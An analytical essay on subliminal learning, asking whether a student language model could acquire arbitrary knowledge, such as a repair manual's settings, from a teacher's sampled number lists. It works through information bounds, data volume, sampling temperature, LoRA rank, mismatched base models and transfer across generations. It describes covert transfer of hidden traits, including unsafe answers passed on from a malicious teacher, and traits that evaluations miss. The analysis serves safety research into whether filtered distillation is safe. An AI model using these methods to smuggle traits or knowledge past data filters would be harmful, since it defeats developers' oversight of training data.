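No published experiment appears to have taught a teacher arbitrary facts, trained a student on the teacher's sampled numbers or code, and tested the student on those facts. The closest experiments each leave out part of that test. Blank and colleagues passed random steering vectors, about 750 bits each, through sampled numbers, but a student could not state what its vector contained. Morgulis and Hewitt encoded a false sentence about Barack Obama in number lists, but the sentence combined a person and a company that the student already knew.

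The French rule comes closest to usable new knowledge that a student acquired from sampled numbers. It linked a familiar trigger to a familiar behaviour, whereas learning a random fact about a watch would mean linking a part to one setting out of hundreds. There is even less evidence for code. Dubiński and colleagues used numbers, word lists and answers to everyday instructions as carriers, but no programs.

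## Could more data, another temperature or other sampling choices close the gap?

The cat teacher's 10,000 number lists can reveal at most about 61,000 bits about the teacher. The watch-repair manual contains about six million bits, roughly 100 times as many. Its arbitrary settings, orderings and exceptions alone contain about 530,000 bits, roughly nine times as many as the lists. Neither gap is large by the standards of AI training, where developers can often produce a hundred times more data by spending more money.

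At the cat teacher's 0.20 bits per token, six million bits would take at least 30 million tokens. The rate for a teacher fine-tuned on a manual is probably lower. At an illustrative 0.01 bits per token, the minimum is

6,000,000 ÷ 0.01 = 600 million tokens,

or 12 million lists of 50 tokens. Dubiński and colleagues used about a third as many tokens to pass on the French rule, and a million worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each would exceed the minimum. So the small amount of information in each token doesn't guarantee that a large distillation set is safe.

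### Irrelevant information and noise raise the requirement

These minimums assume that everything distinguishing the teacher from the base model concerns the manual, and that the student recovers all of it. Suppose instead that only a share r of the distinguishing information concerns the manual, and that training recovers a share e of that. Passing on B bits at κ bits per token then takes

n = B / (κ × r × e) tokens.

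If r is 1% and e is 10% (both invented), the 600 million tokens become 600 billion.

Nobody has measured either share for a teacher with a body of knowledge, but earlier experiments show how far actual transfer can fall below the limit. Dividing an experiment's tokens by the bits its students acquired gives a rough rate in tokens per bit.

| Basis for the rate | Tokens per bit | Tokens for 530,000 bits | Tokens for 6 million bits |
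|---|---|---|---|
| KL limit, cat teacher | 5 | 2.7 million | 30 million |
| KL limit, 0.01 bits per token | 100 | 53 million | 600 million |
| Random vectors | 6,700 | 3.5 billion | 40 billion |
| One animal out of 16 | 125,000 | 66 billion | 750 billion |
| French rule | 1.3 to 3.4 million | 0.7 to 1.8 trillion | 8 to 20 trillion |

The random vectors conveyed about 750 bits in 100,000 lists. Choosing an animal takes four bits, and a standard dataset has 10,000 lists. The French rule takes 50 to 130 bits to describe, and it first appeared after about 3.4 million lists.

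These rates are not forecasts. The cat lists could have carried other information alongside the preference, so counting four bits understates what they might pass on. On the other hand, the rates may be too high for a memorised oil setting, which probably doesn't act on the teacher at every token as a prompt or steering vector does. The measured rates also differ by a factor of up to 500.

A rate can also get worse as the dataset grows, because quadrupling the data adds at most one bit about any direction the student has already measured well.

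### Fresh lists help more than repeated ones

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000, 25,800 or 500,000 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. With 10,000 lists, only students with low-rank LoRA adapters acquired a clear preference. With 500,000, students acquired a strong preference at every LoRA rank tested and under full fine-tuning.

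More passes through the same lists were a poor substitute for new lists. Feng and colleagues trained some students for 40 passes through 10,000 lists. Within a few passes, the students could reproduce their training lists and had stopped getting better at predicting new ones. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but the higher-rank students never reached the level that 25,800 lists produced in two passes. Feng and colleagues argue that each new list makes memorising more complicated but doesn't make the teacher's general tendencies more complicated to learn. By Chen and colleagues' account, repeated passes would also repeat the same sampling noise.

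More data can also make the acquired trait more specific. Dong and colleagues counted a target as standing out if it gained more than every other candidate on a fixed list. When they increased the dataset from 1,000 to 40,000 examples, the number of animals that stood out rose from 2 of 16 to 14. For plants, it rose from 2 of 16 to 11 between 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With little data, a student whose teacher prefers tigers might favour lions instead. But picking the right animal from four similar ones takes only two more bits, so a student that has already narrowed the choice that far gains little information from 40 times as much data.

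In the same study, other kinds of trait transferred more strongly with more data. A teacher fine-tuned on GSM8K wrote number lists that improved students' scores on both GSM8K and MATH, a harder test, and larger datasets improved them more. Control datasets had much less effect. The students probably had most of this mathematical ability already, as the 13-parameter experiment suggests. When the teacher had a malicious system prompt, its students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after training on 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for controls.

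However, traits can compete. When a prompt gave the teacher a favourite animal and a favourite plant, the one mentioned second transferred only weakly until the dataset was large. A teacher with thousands of settings to pass on might have the same problem on a much larger scale.

More data doesn't always strengthen transfer. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an effect that grew from 3.2 to 9.9 percentage points as the number of examples rose from 512 to 8,000, but it also reports settings where more data didn't help.

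### Ordinary data can strengthen a conditional rule

Mixing a teacher's number lists with ordinary ones can help students learn a rule tied to a trigger, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers told a Qwen3-8B teacher to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 number lists for prompts that contained a particular name. Students trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same lists with a much larger number of ordinary ones, written without the German instruction for prompts without that name. Students trained on the mixture gave German answers to up to 72.0% of prompts with the name and to none of the control prompts.

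Anyone with a copy of the base model could generate the ordinary lists, so they add no information about the teacher to the dataset. They can only help the student recover more of what is already there, which raises e in the formula above. Clarke and colleagues suggest how. In the German teacher's lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so the student can associate the change with the task, which is absent when someone asks for a story. The ordinary lists contain the task without the change, which makes the name the more likely cause.

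Longer training on the German teacher's lists did not have this effect, and training on 20 times as many lists produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. Adding unrelated instruction data weakened the rule. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed transfer. The difference may be because the name in Clarke's mixtures marked which lists came from the German teacher.

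A developer who tests one batch of data can therefore miss an effect that appears once the batch is part of a larger collection.

### The best temperature differs from token to token

Sampling temperature T acts on the teacher's raw scores, or logits, just as label temperature does: a token with logit z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose that learning the manual shifts each logit by a small amount u. The natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the base model's is then

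u/T − ln E[exp(u/T)],

where E is an average over the base model's probabilities at that temperature. The KL divergence is the average of this expression over the teacher's probabilities. Write m for the base model's average of u/T. For small shifts, the first term averages m + Var(u)/T² and the second is about m + Var(u)/(2T²). Subtracting gives

KL ≈ Var(u)/(2T²), in natural-log units.

Var(u) is the variance of the shift across the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities at temperature T. Lowering the temperature increases the KL divergence through the division by T², but it also concentrates probability on one token, which reduces the variance.

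The table shows the combined effect for two tokens whose logits differ by 2, when the shift adds 1 to one of the logits. For a shift of 0.1, the values in the last two columns would be 100 times smaller.

| Sampling temperature | Probability of the likelier token | Var(u) | Var(u)/T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| 0.8 | 92.4% | 0.070 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.049 |

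The best temperature here is about 0.83, which makes the signal only 5% stronger than at a temperature of 1. In general, the best temperature for two tokens is the gap between their logits divided by 2.4. For a gap of 6, it is 2.5, and the signal is five times as strong as at a temperature of 1. But where the gap is 0.5, a temperature of 2.5 cuts the signal to about a sixth of its strength at a temperature of 1. A list contains both kinds of position, so changing the temperature strengthens the signal at some positions and weakens it at others, and is unlikely to make it 100 times as strong overall.

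### Near-ties at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the teacher always writes its most probable token, which is called greedy sampling. Most small shifts in its logits then don't change which token it writes, but a shift can change the token when two logits are nearly tied. Suppose the base model's logit for 4 is 0.05 higher than its logit for 7, and the teacher's shift raises 7 by 0.1 relative to 4. The teacher will write 7 every time in that context, where the base model would write 4, even though there is no sampling noise. These are the divergence tokens, which Schrodi and colleagues put at about 5% to 18% of all tokens.

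This gives a rough ceiling for greedy lists. If a tenth of the teacher's digits differ from the base model's, recording whether each digit differs takes at most 0.47 bits per digit. Recording which of the nine other digits replaced it adds an average of 0.32 bits. The total is 0.79 bits per digit, or about 236,000 bits over 300,000 digits. That is nearly four times the KL limit for the cat teacher's lists, but only a twenty-fifth of the manual's size. The true figure is probably much lower, because this calculation counts each changed digit separately, while a single preference can change thousands of them.

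A greedy teacher also always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so more data would require new prompts. The template that Nief and colleagues used allows about 640,000 different prompts.

In their tests, no temperature worked best for every animal. Greedy sampling transferred the preference for cats most strongly, while the preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. They suggest that the cat teacher put high probability on the digits it changed, and that the eagle teacher spread its probability across several digits, which greedy sampling would hide. They haven't tested this directly. At a very high temperature, all tokens become about equally likely and the signal disappears.

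Many programs also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either method removes the information in the teacher's rarer choices. But the cut-off can also expose a small difference between the models, because a token just below it in the base model and just above it in the teacher will appear only in the teacher's lists. When Zur and colleagues excluded tokens with a probability below 5%, transfer for owls fell by about half but did not stop.

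Truncation can also hide a trait when researchers test the student. Feng and colleagues sampled answers with the model's default truncation and separately measured the probability of "cat". This probability rose before "cat" began to appear in the answers.

### Probabilities remove the sampling noise

Developers who run both models can avoid sampling noise by training the student on the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues note that this is a common way to train a smaller model from a larger one. They also describe the growing use of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. Some methods keep only the K most likely tokens at each position to save storage or computation. One variant uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote.

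Labels that include fewer tokens can strengthen transfer. When Tang and colleagues passed a preference for bears between copies of Pythia-160M, transfer was strongest with the top 5 to 30 tokens and weaker with all 50,304. Tokens related to bears appeared among the teacher's ten most likely more than a hundred times as often as among the base model's. With only one token, the students' general language ability deteriorated too much for a fair comparison.

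With probabilities, the size of the channel is no longer the main constraint. Ten 16-bit probabilities take up 160 bits, so 37,500 positions, or about 750 number lists, could hold the entire manual. But the student can learn the amount of oil for a pivot only if the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text depend on that amount, and if the student can separate that dependence from everything else. Even with probabilities, Dubiński's student learned only part of a function of about 3,300 bits.

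How a teacher acquired a trait also affects how much of that trait it passes on. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on documents that included statements about people's love of bears. Moving those statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference for bears about as strong, but substantially reduced its transfer to students. A test of a teacher's knowledge of the manual might similarly fail to predict how much its students learn.

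### Is subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA?

In experiments by Nief and colleagues, the share of student models' answers naming cats peaked at 39.0% with rank-8 LoRA and fell to 1.2% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning did not pass on the preference for cats. If this held generally, a developer could avoid passing on such preferences by training all of the student's weights.

Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak in transfer at a middle rank when they used one learning rate for every rank, as Nief and colleagues had done. But the lowest ranks need much larger rates under the scaling that both groups used, and when Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 lists, rank-1 students named cats in 87% of answers and fully fine-tuned students in 3%. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Feng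 and colleagues selected the learning rate that produced the strongest trait in a student that still wrote coherent text, so their figures show how strong transfer can be rather than its typical strength.

Results from three other groups are consistent with this. Morgulis and Hewitt, in *Subliminal Steering*, passed preferences from steered teachers to students with full fine-tuning, as Tang and colleagues did in Pythia-160M. Amjith and colleagues trained students on 100,000 lists and found little difference between ranks. The log-probability of the teacher's trait rose by an average of 5.6 bits at rank 8 and 4.9 bits at rank 256.

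The amount of data may also explain a disagreement about optimisers. Blank and colleagues trained on 10,000 lists and concluded that an adaptive optimiser such as Adam was necessary. Nief and colleagues found that plain gradient descent worked about as well. Feng and colleagues ran plain gradient descent twice, for 4,500 steps each time. The preference passed with 100,000 different lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. With Adam, the preference also passed with the repeated lists.

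Feng and colleagues see low rank as one form of regularisation, a restriction on training that favours simple changes to a model. With another form, a penalty on the size of the weights, rank-256 students acquired the preference for cats from 10,000 lists about as strongly as rank-8 students did without a penalty. On this view, the preference is one of the simplest changes that help the student fit the lists, so restricting training makes the student more likely to acquire it.

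A repair manual is complex, and Feng and colleagues suggest that more complex traits may need higher ranks. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, they found that transfer peaked at ranks of 8 to 64. A rank-1 adapter would also be too small to store the full manual. For about 200 large weight matrices, it has roughly 1.6 million parameters, which could store 1.6 to 3.2 million bits at one to two bits each. Higher-rank adapters have enough room, but they need more data even to acquire a preference.

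### Transfer is weaker between different base models

A filtered student and an unfiltered teacher would normally have different base models. Tang and colleagues measured how much this difference affects the transfer of animal preferences through sampled numbers. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

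| Base models of teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, identical | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, identical | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
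| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The OLMo pairs with the same initial weights and different corpora are the closest match to a model trained once on filtered data and once on unfiltered data. Transfer within these pairs was much weaker than between identical models. But a filter may remove only a small part of the corpus, such as the 8.42% of documents removed in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two resulting models could be more alike than the two models in an OLMo pair.

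Giving the teacher a different base model from the student's protected less against transfer when students trained on probabilities. The preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 pairs, the teacher with a different base passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model. Transfer was sometimes much stronger in one direction than in the other, so a preference that doesn't pass from one model to another may still pass in reverse.

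More data can partly make up for a mismatch between teacher and student models. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was one of five models, such as GPT or Claude, then trained a Gemma student on output that mentioned none of the names. With 20,000 to 100,000 examples, depending on the name, the student ranked the assigned identity first in all five cases. But choosing one of five familiar names takes only 2.3 bits of information.

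### What survives successive generations

If each student becomes the next student's teacher, no step can add information about the original teacher, and some may be lost. Vo and colleagues tested how well a preference for owls survived ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on number lists from the one before. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. After the first step, the rate fell on average by about 10% of its previous value per generation. The preference might fade faster in other chains, given how Vo and colleagues chose their teachers.

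A test with the wrong system prompt could also miss a trait that a student had learned. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every question. Nief and colleagues found a similar dependence on the system prompt after a single generation. Their students named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% under an empty one, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

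A preference for owls can survive a noisy copy because every student already has the concept of an owl. The student has no such prior knowledge of an oil setting, so it would pass a wrong value on to the next generation. If each setting had an independent 90% chance of surviving one generation, a repair that depended on 20 settings would survive intact about 12% of the time after one generation and about 1.5% after two.
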